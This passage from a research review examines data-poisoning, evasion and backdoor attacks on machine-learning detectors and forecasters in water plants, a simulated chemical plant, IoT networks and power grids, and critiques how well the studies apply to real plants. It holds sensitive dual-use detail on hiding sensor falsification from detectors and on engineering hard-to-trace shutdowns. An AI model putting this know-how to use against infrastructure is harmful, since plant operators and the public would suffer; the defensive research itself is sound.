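In the mildest test, the two detectors differed only in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The attacker assumed plain gradient descent, while the real detector used Momentum or Adam, two common alternatives. According to the paper's text, poisoning succeeded against the gradient-descent detector in 32 of 60 settings. Of those 32 successes, 13 (40%) carried over to Momentum and 9 (28%) to Adam.

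The paper's table of results suggests that these percentages are too low. It lists 30 settings, with 16 successes against the original detector. The figure of 60 in the text seems to come from counting each setting twice, once for each alternative optimiser. Of the 16 successes, 13 carried over to Momentum (81%) and 9 to Adam (56%). In another six settings, poison that had failed against the original detector worked against at least one of the others. Not knowing the optimiser therefore seems to hinder an attacker only modestly.

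The next test changed the sequence length. Poison designed for a shorter sequence than the detector used worked in nine of ten combinations with each method, while poison designed for a longer one usually failed. An attacker unsure of the length would do better to guess short. However, the researchers added all the poison to the training set at once, without checking whether the new detector would have flagged any of it. In a plant, some of those samples might never have reached the training set.

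The hardest test replaced the autoencoder with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns along the time series. The researchers tried 70 settings, and the poison didn't hide the attack in any of them. It reduced the convolutional detector's residual by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to bring the attack below the threshold, so a milder attack might have got through. Because the researchers tried only one convolutional design, the result doesn't show that such networks resist poison made specifically for them.

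### Why the team first found the detector robust

Kravchik and Shabtai had used the same two methods in 2020, when their detector withstood all ten SWaT attacks at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four got past the detector, including one that needed no poison because it was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped that attack, and adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that the strong internal regularities of physical processes make a detector hard to manipulate.

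The later papers don't discuss this result, so the explanation has to come from comparing the methods. The 2020 detector rebuilt sequences of only two readings, the easiest length to poison in 2021, so the later success isn't obviously due to a weaker detector. The number of signals doesn't explain it either, because for attacks 33 and 36, the four signals that had blocked poisoning in 2020 were the same four that the detector modelled in 2021, when poisoning succeeded.

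The biggest change was in the attacks. In 2020 the researchers used the false values recorded at the test bed, most of which were far outside the normal range. During attack 32, for example, LIT-301 read 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. In 2021 they simulated the attacks by altering normal data, changing the level by no more than the width of its normal range.

The 2021 detector worked on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, and its last layer could not produce a value above 1. If the two papers scaled the data in the same way, the value recorded in attack 32 would have been 1.314 on that scale. By this rough calculation, even a perfectly poisoned network would have been wrong by at least 0.314. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so the detector would still have caught the recorded attack, however long the poisoning lasted.

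The imitation also gave the attacker a better starting point. In 2020 the researchers did not have the true levels, so they had to work backwards from the attack to find a first sample that raised no alert. In 2021 they could start from the true signal, as a real attacker at the sensor could.

The retraining method also changed between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 the researchers added the poison to an existing training set ten times as long as the attack. In 2021 they updated the existing model with the new poison and the last part of the old data. They also tried drawing old and new data at random, which required more poison but did not change their overall findings. The need for more poison agrees with the theory, in which a longer memory reduces the effect of each poisoned point. Similarly, in the 2020 experiments on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion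 to the size of the training set.

The two results are compatible. Retraining may never hide a wildly abnormal reading, but an attacker who can do damage with readings near the normal range has a much better chance of getting them accepted. Which case applies depends on the plant, particularly on how far a reading must be from normal before the controller does something harmful.

### How far these results apply to a working plant

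The central finding comes from one team's experiments on closely related autoencoders. The experiments are several years old, and no one seems to have replicated them independently. Ozbek and colleagues, writing in August 2026, cite only two papers on poisoning industrial detectors that retrain during operation, those from 2021 and 2022. They add that corruption of these detectors' training data has received much less direct study than evasion.

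Recent work on related problems gives some reason to take this risk seriously. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on models that learn continuously from IoT network traffic. A standard drift detector raised no alarms that coincided with the mislabelled samples, though its alarms did coincide with some samples with added noise. These models learn from labelled network data, not water levels, but the experiment suggests that a drift alarm is an unreliable warning of poisoning.

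*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points to a complication for detectors that keep old examples so they don't forget earlier training. Clean stored examples limit gradual poisoning, but a corrupted one affects every later update.

Full knowledge of the detector is a strong assumption, though perhaps less limiting than it sounds. Kloft and Laskov defend it by arguing that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, and that anyone who can observe the same data can train a close copy. The optimiser tests partly support them, but a copy trained on the right data with the wrong kind of network failed in all 70 settings. An attacker would at least need to find out what kind of detector the plant uses, which might be in a supplier's documentation.

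Research on controllers, rather than detectors, shows that attackers don't always need full knowledge. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes an attack on the data engineers use to design a controller, and the attacker doesn't need to know the design procedure. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows how to alter such data without changing its anomaly scores. Both attacks assume the attacker can change the collected data directly, which is more access than a single false sensor provides.

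A more serious limitation is that the poisoned detectors modelled at most four of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators. If a detector covered the whole plant, an attacker falsifying just one level would have to keep many more relationships between signals consistent. Kravchik and Shabtai recommended adding signals for this reason. Their evidence for it now looks mixed, but the later papers didn't test a detector of the whole plant.

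Testing on static recordings probably does the most to overstate how well the attack works. In a recording, the valve and pump behave the same way whatever false level the researchers insert. In a real plant, the controller would act on that level. If the reading were slightly too low, the controller would let in extra water, and the inflow meter and valve position would show the change. The attacker would have to predict these side effects and keep them from raising an alert too.

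The false readings could also cause the damage too early. In the toy example, the reading before the last retraining is already 59.5, just short of the attacker's target of 60. If 60 makes the tank overflow, 59.5 probably will too, and the overflow would alert the operators. Gradual poisoning through a sensor is therefore most useful when the harm depends on timing or on a sharp limit, because the attacker can then send readings close to the final value without consequences. When the team moved on to a simulated chemical plant whose controllers did respond, predicting the response became one of the attacker's main difficulties.

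## How much damage does corrupted stored data do?

An attacker who can change a plant's stored records avoids most of the difficulties of gradual poisoning, because the controller never acts on the false values. If engineers train a new detector directly on the archive, no older detector screens the data first either. The corrupted data affects the new detector in the same way whether an attacker or an accident corrupted it.

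### How attack readings get into an archive of normal operation

Ozbek and colleagues describe several ways attack readings can get into training data. The simplest is a missing label. If nobody recorded an intrusion, its readings stay in the archive as normal data.

A misaligned time window can have the same result even if the plant kept good notes. Suppose an attack lasted from 14:00 to 15:00 local time, but the historian stores its timestamps in another time zone. An engineer who deletes the readings stamped 14:00 to 15:00 would remove an hour of normal data and keep the attack. Similarly, if one export marks attack periods and another has no such column, a script that merges them and fills the blanks with "normal" would mislabel every attack in the second file. An intruder with access to the historian could also edit the records directly.

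SWaT recovers slowly after an attack, which also makes it hard to say which readings the attack affected, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors. An engineer who removed only the readings taken during the attack would leave the abnormal readings from the recovery in the archive.

Even public benchmarks contain such errors. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found a SWaT attack whose start and end matched no event on the test bed's list. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of the 259 series in a widely used Yahoo collection have anomalies in the part meant for training. A working plant's archive, which far fewer people have examined, is unlikely to be cleaner. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) point out in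 *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that the operator usually can't tell how much of the data is contaminated.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage by training eleven detectors on SWaT readings. They set a contamination budget p of 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the N clean training readings, which gave them k = pN readings to add or alter. They spent this budget in three ways:

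- Random injection adds k attack readings, chosen at random, to the training data as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the k attack readings closest to the average clean reading.
- Feature-noise injection adds no readings but puts random noise on k of the normal ones.

With injection, the attack readings make up k/(N + k) of the final training set, so a 10% budget produces a set with about 9.1% attack data. The researchers ran every combination with three random seeds, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

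The validation and test data stayed clean. After each training run, the researchers used labelled validation data to choose a new detection threshold, so an outdated threshold can't explain the poor scores. Many plants couldn't do this, because they have few labelled attacks and might calibrate the detector on data from the same corrupted archive.

The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training, the largest drop in that score under any kind and amount of contamination, and the resulting lowest score.

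| Detector | Basis for judging a reading | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | how well a network rebuilds a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | density around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | angles to its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | how well a network rebuilds that one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
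| k-nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the main patterns in which signals vary together | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histogram detector | how common each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | distance to clusters of training readings | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
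| Isolation forest | how few random cuts separate it from other readings | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | distance from a centre that ignores extreme readings | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

The best detectors on clean data were among the worst on contaminated data. Randomly injecting 1% attack data cut the score of the LSTM autoencoder, a network with a memory for sequences, from 0.881 to 0.440. The local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398, k-nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335 and the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305. Larger amounts of attack data, up to 10%, did hardly any more harm to the LSTM autoencoder. The simpler autoencoder declined gradually, reaching its lowest score at 10%.

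At their worst, the three neighbour-based detectors scored about 0.22, the baseline for a detector that always raises an alert. They failed by raising too few alerts rather than too many, and each missed more than about 70% of the attack readings in at least one test.

PCA's F1 never fell by more than 0.045, and isolation forest's never fell below its clean score. Isolation forest's stability is of limited use, however, because it missed 42% of the attack readings even after clean training, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. An operator who was sure the archive was clean would gain about 0.07 in F1 by choosing the LSTM autoencoder over PCA. If 1% of the archive were randomly chosen attack data, the LSTM autoencoder would score at least 0.32 lower than PCA.

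### Why detectors that rely on near neighbours break

Suppose a detector's training data consist of 1,000 tank levels very close to 50, and someone adds 10 readings of 60 from an attack, equal to 1% of the original data. A k-nearest-neighbours detector scores a new reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading. Before the contamination, that distance was about 10 for an attack reading of 60. Afterwards it is zero, because ten training readings are also 60. The average of the training data moves only from 50 to 50.1, so a detector that measures distance from the average would still find the attack reading 9.9 units away.

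PCA also benefits from using all the data at once. It finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation across the plant, and a small share of stray readings barely changes them. Isolation forest combines 100 decision trees, each built from 256 readings. If attack readings make up 1% of the data, a typical tree would contain two or three of them, too few to make an attack look common.

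Neighbour-based detectors are sensitive to fine detail, which makes them fragile but probably also explains why they score highly on clean data. They can flag a reading that lies in a small gap between normal states, while a detector that summarises the whole plant may miss it.

A detector that withstands stray attack readings may not withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite work by Rubinstein and colleagues, who distorted PCA detectors with data designed for that purpose. Gradual poisoning can also defeat a detector based on an average.

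The benchmark may also make neighbour-based detectors look more fragile than they would be against a new attack. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split the readings at random, so consecutive seconds of one attack could fall in both the training and the test data. They trained the neighbour-based detectors on samples of 50,000 readings. At 1% contamination, each sample would contain about 500 attack readings, or roughly one for every two minutes of recorded attack. The experiment therefore shows that a detector trained on parts of an attack tends to miss the rest of it, but not that an old attack in the archive would make a detector miss a different one.

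*COMET* (2026), which presents another detector that uses distances to stored examples, supports this interpretation. In its tests, artificial anomalies occupied 5, 10 or 25% of the training period, and the detector remained robust on four of five data sets. The detector scores each reading by its average distance to several neighbours, so a few bad examples have little effect unless they lie close to the reading being scored. An attacker who knows what the planned attack will look like in the data could place bad examples close to those readings.

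Neither kind of injection in the benchmark did this. Similarity-targeted injection chose attack readings near the average of all normal operation, but such readings may be far from the planned attack. At low budgets, it often did less harm than random injection, which covered so many different attacks that some of its readings would resemble almost any attack in the test data.

The LSTM autoencoder's collapse should be interpreted cautiously because many of the data windows may have joined moments that were minutes or hours apart in the plant. The researchers sampled individual attack readings, added them to the normal sequence and then cut the result into windows of 30. A missing label would leave behind a continuous stretch of attack data, which might do more damage or less.

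### Why random noise is a weak test

Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but it was a mild form of corruption. The noise added to each signal had a standard deviation equal to 15% of the signal's own, so a tank level with a standard deviation of 100 mm would receive noise with a standard deviation of 15 mm. The errors were as likely to be high as low, and an error in the tank level was unrelated to errors in the inflow or the pump state.

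Errors like these largely cancel out, and averaging 1,000 altered readings would leave a typical error of about half a millimetre. Averaging would not reduce a steady bias of 15 mm. An attacker could also shift the level and inflow readings together, so that the detector learned a false but consistent relationship between them. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level and say that their result doesn't cover biased, coordinated or persistent corruption.

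### Poisoned intrusion detectors for IoT networks

Most research on poisoning in IoT systems concerns models that examine network traffic, not temperatures or water levels. Many of these models learn from examples labelled as normal traffic or a type of attack, so an attacker can corrupt the labels as well as the data.

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared four poisoning techniques on three data sets. Label flipping gives examples the wrong label. Feature impersonation changes malicious examples to resemble normal traffic. The other two techniques add extreme or noisy values and artificial outliers. The researchers retrained a random forest, a gradient boosting model, a logistic regression model and a deep neural network on each poisoned data set.

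Label flipping did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network were affected most, while the random forest and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, were affected less. Artificial outliers did the least harm. Feature impersonation had little effect except on CICIoT2023, the data set with 33 types of attack. This ranking agrees with the SWaT benchmark, where attack readings passed off as normal, which amount to flipped labels, did harm and random noise did almost none.

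Wulnye and colleagues don't state how much of the training data they poisoned, so their 40% figure can't be compared with the losses in the SWaT benchmark. Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on these data. On clean CICIoT2023 traffic, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% but an F1 of only 0.74.

### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends every participant the current weights w of the shared model. Each participant i trains on its own private data set Dᵢ and returns only the change in the weights, Δᵢ. In the most common scheme, the server then takes an average, weighted by the amount of data:

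new w = w + Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × Δᵢ

where |D| is the total amount of data. A participant with a tenth of the data therefore has a tenth of the influence, but the server can't inspect the data behind a suspicious update.

In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026) used 100 simulated IoT gateways to measure how well averaging limits contamination. Their detectors learned from unlabelled traffic, 10% of which came from attacks. Attack traffic made up half of the data at each compromised gateway, so about 20 gateways were compromised. The table gives F1 scores on three network traffic datasets.

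| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, clean data | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Central, contaminated data | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Federated, contaminated data | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Federated, with suspicious updates left out | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

Averaging alone helped a little on two collections and hurt slightly on the third. Leaving out the group of updates furthest from the shared model recovered most of the loss. But these scores are based on the best possible threshold for each model, and the attack traffic wasn't designed to escape the filter.

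Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, studied a deliberate attack on a detector for water plants. They divided SWaT's record of normal operation among ten simulated plants, three of them malicious. To make the shared autoencoder accept a few chosen attacks, the malicious plants mixed recorded attacks into their training data until attack sequences made up half of it, or about 15% of the training data across all ten plants.

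The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times, varying which plants were malicious and which attacks were chosen. In 11 runs, the poisoning measurably lowered recall on the chosen attacks, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Across all 20 runs, average recall on those attacks fell from 0.198 to 0.133. Overall F1 barely changed, from 0.771 to 0.773, so an operator watching only that score would not have noticed the damage.

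The detector already missed about 80% of the chosen attack readings before the poisoning, so it's unclear how much a better detector would lose. On WADI, the same kind of poisoning never lowered recall on the chosen attacks by as much as one point. On SWaT, replacing the average with a median or discarding extreme values reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Uncompromised plants also differ from one another, so a poisoned update may not stand out.

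How the server combines the models can matter more than how much data an attacker corrupts. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had one of three participants flip up to 60% of its labels in ordinary network traffic. Each participant trained 100 decision trees, and the server pooled them and took a majority vote. With 60% of the attacker's labels flipped, the attacker's own model dropped to 84.33% accuracy, but the shared model stayed at 99.96%, the same as without poisoning, because the 200 honest trees outvoted the other 100. This was a single experiment, and Muallem and colleagues expect averaging to protect less, because it mixes the poisoned weights into the shared model.

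Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work in which averaging removed most of the effect of mislabelled data, but also attacks that lowered the shared model's accuracy by 25%.

### Backdoors in fault detection

The contamination described so far makes a detector worse all the time, at least for some attacks. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until the attacker adds a chosen pattern, called a trigger, to its input. If x is a normal input and δ the trigger, the attacker wants the model f to give:

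f(x) = the correct answer, and f(x + δ) = the answer the attacker chose

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that finds voltage faults in a power network. They used simulated data from the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test model of a local distribution grid. The fault detector turns a snapshot of the network into a list of numbers, does the same for short written descriptions such as "no fault", and picks the description whose numbers best match the snapshot's.

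The trigger is a slight alteration that varies from snapshot to snapshot, made by a second network, an autoencoder, that trains together with the fault detector. During training, the autoencoder alters some of the snapshots without faults, which keep their correct label, and the detector learns to associate the alterations with "no fault". When the attacker later passes a snapshot of a real fault through the autoencoder, the detector reports no fault.

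Jean and Kuniyilh report that a backdoor attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned and grew stronger as that share rose. On data without the trigger, the backdoored model had an F1 of 0.84, against 0.88 for a clean model. An operator might easily attribute that difference to chance, especially without a clean model for comparison.

The attacker needs much more than access to an archive, which makes success at 10% less alarming. The trigger network has to train alongside the detector or at least receive feedback from its training. During the attack, someone must also intercept the live data and run it through that network before it reaches the detector. The design came from *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), where it succeeded more than 90% of the time on data from wearable motion sensors. Grid voltages have to obey physical laws that don't apply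 to a person's movements, and Jean and Kuniyilh don't test whether the altered snapshots still obey them. They also leave defences to future work.

Jean and Kuniyilh also don't report how a clean model performs on faults that have passed through the trigger network. If the rewriting removes some of the signs of a fault, a clean model might miss the fault too. Part of the apparent backdoor would then be ordinary evasion, which needs no poisoning.

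An attack reported as successful can also do rather little damage. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) counts its attack as successful with 20% of the data poisoned, although the model still had an F1 of about 0.7 on data with the trigger.

An attacker needed to do less during training to plant a backdoor in a water system's detector. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction Based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues added combinations of pump and valve states that never occur in normal operation, together with genuine sensor readings, to the training data of the detector, an autoencoder. Reporting one of these combinations during an attack made the detector classify the plant as normal, whatever the sensors showed. Four of the five versions of the backdoor worked against the 14 attacks in the BATADAL data, and the best concealed them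 completely.

An engineer could block that trigger with a rule that rejects impossible pump and valve states. Triggers in continuous readings may be harder to catch. *BadTime* (2025) planted a backdoor in models that forecast several related quantities, and the two anomaly detectors in its tests detected the trigger no better than chance. Poisoning more of the training data made the attack stronger without making the trigger easier to detect.

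## Can false data shut down a plant or interrupt a service?

False data interrupts a service only when a controller, a safety system or a person acts on it. That can happen in four ways:

- A controller acts on a false value until the real process crosses a safety limit.
- A false value itself crosses a safety limit, and the plant stops although nothing is physically wrong.
- A model raises a false alarm, and an automatic response to the alarm interrupts the service.
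- A wrong forecast, or a control rule learned from false data, leads to bad decisions.

False sensor readings can force a safety shutdown, in which case poisoning helps the attacker only by preventing a detector from flagging those readings. When a poisoned model raises false alarms, makes wrong forecasts or learns faulty control rules, its errors cause the damage directly.

The main experiments are all simulations. In them, a shutdown means a simulated quantity crossed a limit, and a power cut means the scheduled generators couldn't meet demand in a calculation.

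### Driving the process to a real limit

In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues tried to combine poisoning with a forced shutdown in the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant. Twenty controllers keep the process near its targets. The plant shuts down if the reactor's pressure, temperature or liquid level, or the level in the separator or the stripper, crosses a set limit. The attacker knew everything about the plant and the detector but could falsify only one sensor.

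The researchers wanted shutdowns that would be hard to trace. The plant had to stop because of a measurement other than the falsified one, and only after the tampering had ended. They compare this approach to Stuxnet, the malicious software that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran. After a long search they found four suitable attacks, and they poisoned the detector before carrying out each one.

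| Attack | False sensor | Limit that stopped the plant | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoning samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flow of a raw material | high reactor pressure or low stripper level | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | flow out of the separator | high stripper level | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | flow out of the separator | low separator level | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | flow out of the separator | low separator level | 133 | 0 | 4 |

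The 71 remaining alerts in attack 2 came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Without poisoning, the alerts began at the start of the attack.

The false readings caused the shutdowns, while the poisoning suppressed the alerts. Even with a clean detector, the false readings would have stopped the simulated plant unless an operator had responded in time. The experiment couldn't test whether an operator's response would have prevented the shutdowns, because the researchers ran the detector afterwards on a recording of the simulation. They retrained it on the poisoned part of the recording and then ran it on the attack data.

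Attack 2 is the clearest example of a false sensor causing a shutdown elsewhere. The separator collects liquid and passes it to the stripper, which removes leftover raw material from the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 litres a minute enter and leave the separator, and the false sensor adds 2 to the outflow reading. The controller partly closes the valve to bring the reading from 12 back to 10, which cuts the true outflow to 8. Liquid builds up in the separator, and the rising level makes the controls increase the outflow until the sensor reads 12 and the true flow is back at 10.

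When the attacker stops, the sensor correctly reads 10, but the controls' target is still 12, so the valve opens and extra liquid flows into the stripper. In the simulation, the stripper was already close to its upper limit, and this surge pushed it over. An investigator would find an overfull stripper and a flow sensor that was reading correctly when the plant stopped.

In attacks 3 and 4, the false sensor was closer to the cause of the shutdown. It measured the flow out of the separator, and the plant stopped because of the level inside it. Each detector modelled only three or four of the plant's 53 measurements and control variables, and the detector for attack 3 didn't include the separator level. Its lack of alarms after poisoning, shown as zero in the table, is therefore weaker evidence of the poisoning's effect than it appears.

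### Why feedback and timing made poisoning harder

The team poisoned recordings of the same process before attacking the running simulation. Interpolation, which moves the false signal step by step towards the planned attack, succeeded in 52 of 60 combinations of attack size and sequence length, often with one or two samples.

In the running simulation, the controllers' responses to the poisoned readings changed other signals the detector was monitoring, and those changes set off alerts. Blending the normal signal with the attack was no longer enough to avoid detection. For each attack, the researchers had to train a neural network to predict how the other monitored signals would respond to the false one, so they could check the whole set against the detector in advance.

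The same false reading could shut the plant down at one moment and leave it running at another, depending on the state of the process. After four rounds of poisoning, attack 3 shut the plant down more often and with smaller false values than before. Poisoning could therefore stop the plant before the detector had learned to accept the attack.

To avoid this, the researchers trained another model to predict whether a given falsification would cause a shutdown. They poisoned the detector only when a shutdown looked unlikely, and gave the process time to recover. They then waited, sometimes for a long time, until the final attack looked almost certain to succeed. The predictor's F1 score ranged from 0.75 for attack 4 to 1 for attack 2. Its data came from 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack.

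That preparation is the main obstacle to repeating the attack on a real plant. Nobody could rehearse hundreds of shutdowns on a working reactor without being noticed, so an attacker would need a very accurate simulator. Kravchik and colleagues had a perfect one because the simulator was their target. Even so, the gradient-based method was too erratic to use, and all four successful attacks used interpolation.

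They conclude that results from poisoning tests on recorded data don't carry over to plants that respond during an attack, and that researchers should test such attacks under feedback. They also suggest that the controls of the Tennessee Eastman process may be unusually resistant to attack, in which case some real plants would be easier targets.

### Tripping a limit with the false value itself

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can shut down a plant without fooling its anomaly detector. Suppose a plant stops whenever a pressure sensor reads more than 30, and the true pressure is 27. A false reading of 31 stops the plant at once, because the shutdown doesn't wait for the detector to check the reading. The attacker does have to reach a sensor that the shutdown logic uses, and in a hazardous plant that sensor may belong to a separate safety system.

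Kravchik and colleagues found a similar effect while looking for subtler attacks. The controllers could handle small and medium falsifications, but large ones immediately set off the safety alarms and shut the simulated plant down. The team rejected the large falsifications as too conspicuous.

The shutdowns more likely came from the controllers overreacting and quickly driving a real level or pressure out of range than from the false values tripping the limits directly. Most of the team's attacks falsified flow sensors, while the limits apply to pressure, temperature and levels. The researchers also inserted the false values between the process and its controllers. The result shows that crudely falsifying one sensor can stop this simulated plant, but it doesn't test how shutdown logic responds to a false number.

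An obvious attack may also cause a shorter interruption, because engineers who find one sensor reporting an impossible pressure can replace it and restart. If the plant instead stopped because a stripper really was too full, and every sensor now reads correctly, they may restart with the malicious sensor still in place.

### Turning a false alarm into an automatic response

If a water company set its anomaly detector to stop the pumps whenever it raised an alert, an attacker could shut them down by causing an alert during normal operation. Poisoning could do this. In the earlier toy example, it would eventually have made the tank's true level raise an alert. The attacker would then only have to stop falsifying the sensor, and the next true reading would stop the pumps.

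No study discussed so far tests this route from false alarm to lost service. The false-alarm experiment that Cary and Cebul describe comes closest, but it used evasion, and no equipment responded to the alerts.

Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, propose the kind of automatic response that would make the attack possible. Load shedding means cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Their system is meant to stop an attacker who makes a grid unstable and so causes one outage after another. It uses a form of Prony analysis, which breaks a measured signal into waves of the form

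e^(σt) × cos(ωt + φ)

where ω sets how fast the wave oscillates and φ where it starts. If σ is negative, the wave dies away. If σ is positive, it grows, which is a sign of instability. Detection triggers the defence, and a method based on machine learning chooses which customers to disconnect. Tackett and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a small standard test grid.

Someone who could falsify the measurements might imitate a growing wave and make such a system disconnect customers from a stable grid. Poisoning the part that chooses which customers to disconnect could make a justified disconnection useless. Both attacks are inferences from the design, and how easily either would work depends on what else the system checks before it acts.

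For now, false data can probably shut down a plant through an AI model in only a few cases, because most models in plants advise people and don't operate equipment. An operator who trusts a false alarm from the detector might still stop the plant by hand, but could check the tank first.

### False weather and load shedding

Grid operators use load forecasts to decide a day ahead which generators to start. The next day they adjust those generators to the actual load, and if the generators can't meet it, some customers lose power. Write L̂ for the forecast, L for the actual load and r for the reserve, as a share of the forecast. If the operator schedules just enough capacity to cover the forecast and the reserve, then:

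shortfall = L − (1 + r) × L̂

With a reserve of 3%, a forecast of 8,000 megawatts and an actual load of 9,000, the grid is 760 megawatts short.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) describes the first experiments on this. The attacker falsified the temperature forecasts that a load-forecasting model receives from an outside weather service. This is evasion rather than poisoning, since the training data stayed clean. The attacker couldn't see inside the model. In one version, the attacker nudged each temperature up and down and queried the model to see how its forecast changed. In the other, the attacker trained a substitute model on the same historical data and used it to work out the false temperatures.

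The researchers tested three neural networks on Swiss data. With correct temperatures, the average forecast error was between 1.5% and 1.7%. Changing temperatures by at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the error to between 9% and 13%. They then simulated ten weeks of operation with seven generators and no power lines. Attacks that lowered the forecast caused load shedding on 31% of days when the attacker could query the model, and on 27% when the attacker used the substitute. On at least 85% of days, the scheduled generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow the actual load.

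A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added power lines. It used two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Correct forecasts never led to load shedding. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the network and could alter temperature data by 5°F (2.8°C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. In a one-day example on the 118-bus grid, false forecasts at a few buses led to overloaded lines and load shedding.

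Both test grids had over one and a half times the generating capacity needed at the yearly peak. Customers lost power in the simulation because generators that could have supplied them were switched off. The simulated operator kept to the previous day's schedule and could not start extra generators or buy power from neighbours. Real operators watch demand rise during the day and can do both, so the result is less alarming for a real grid. The studies are stronger evidence that small errors in weather data can make a forecast badly wrong than that they would cause blackouts.

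### What later work on forecasts has found

A grid has fewer options while recovering from a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a local network split into four microgrids, small sections that can run on their own. Each microgrid reconnected its customers in stages based on their forecast demand. The attacker falsified a few weather values in the forecasting model's live input, so this was evasion too.

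In the worst-affected microgrid, four false weather values made the restoration plan fail at its second stage, leaving 81% of the load without power. Six false values left 22% of the load unrestored in another microgrid, and eight left 1% unrestored in a third. The fourth microgrid recovered fully.

Small errors caused these failures. When the researchers altered eight values, the plan for the worst-hit microgrid assumed a load of 2,822 kilowatts, 0.8% below the actual load of 2,844. The plan failed because the simulation strictly limited how much the power sources could increase their output at each stage. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than 0.8%, so a plan with so little margin could fail without any attacker. Chao and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping more spare capacity for the later stages.

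False forecasts of electricity prices are more likely to cost money than to interrupt supply. Some factories take part in demand response, which means shifting their electricity use in response to prices or the needs of the grid. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines attacks on the price forecasts these factories rely on. Stronger attacks caused larger errors but also changed the model's inputs more visibly, and the study does not count attacks above a set limit as stealthy. Agah and colleagues describe a related system in which a group of learning programs manages demand response. The system was vulnerable to false live inputs until its designers trained it against a simulated intruder.

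Unlike the 2019 studies, Chen, Xie and colleagues poisoned training data in *Mind the Intention* (2026). They planted a backdoor in models that forecast the output of small energy sources such as solar panels. Earlier backdoors aimed to make the forecast match a simple target pattern when a trigger appeared. This one uses the pattern that most harms decisions based on the forecast.

The researchers simulated three tasks on four test networks. In the task of scheduling generators and batteries, the triggered backdoor raised operating costs to 18.5% above the best achievable, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. Adding electric-car charging increased the figures to 27.8% and 3.1%. Voltages also left their permitted range more often, but even in the task with the most violations, the average rate was 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for a clean model.

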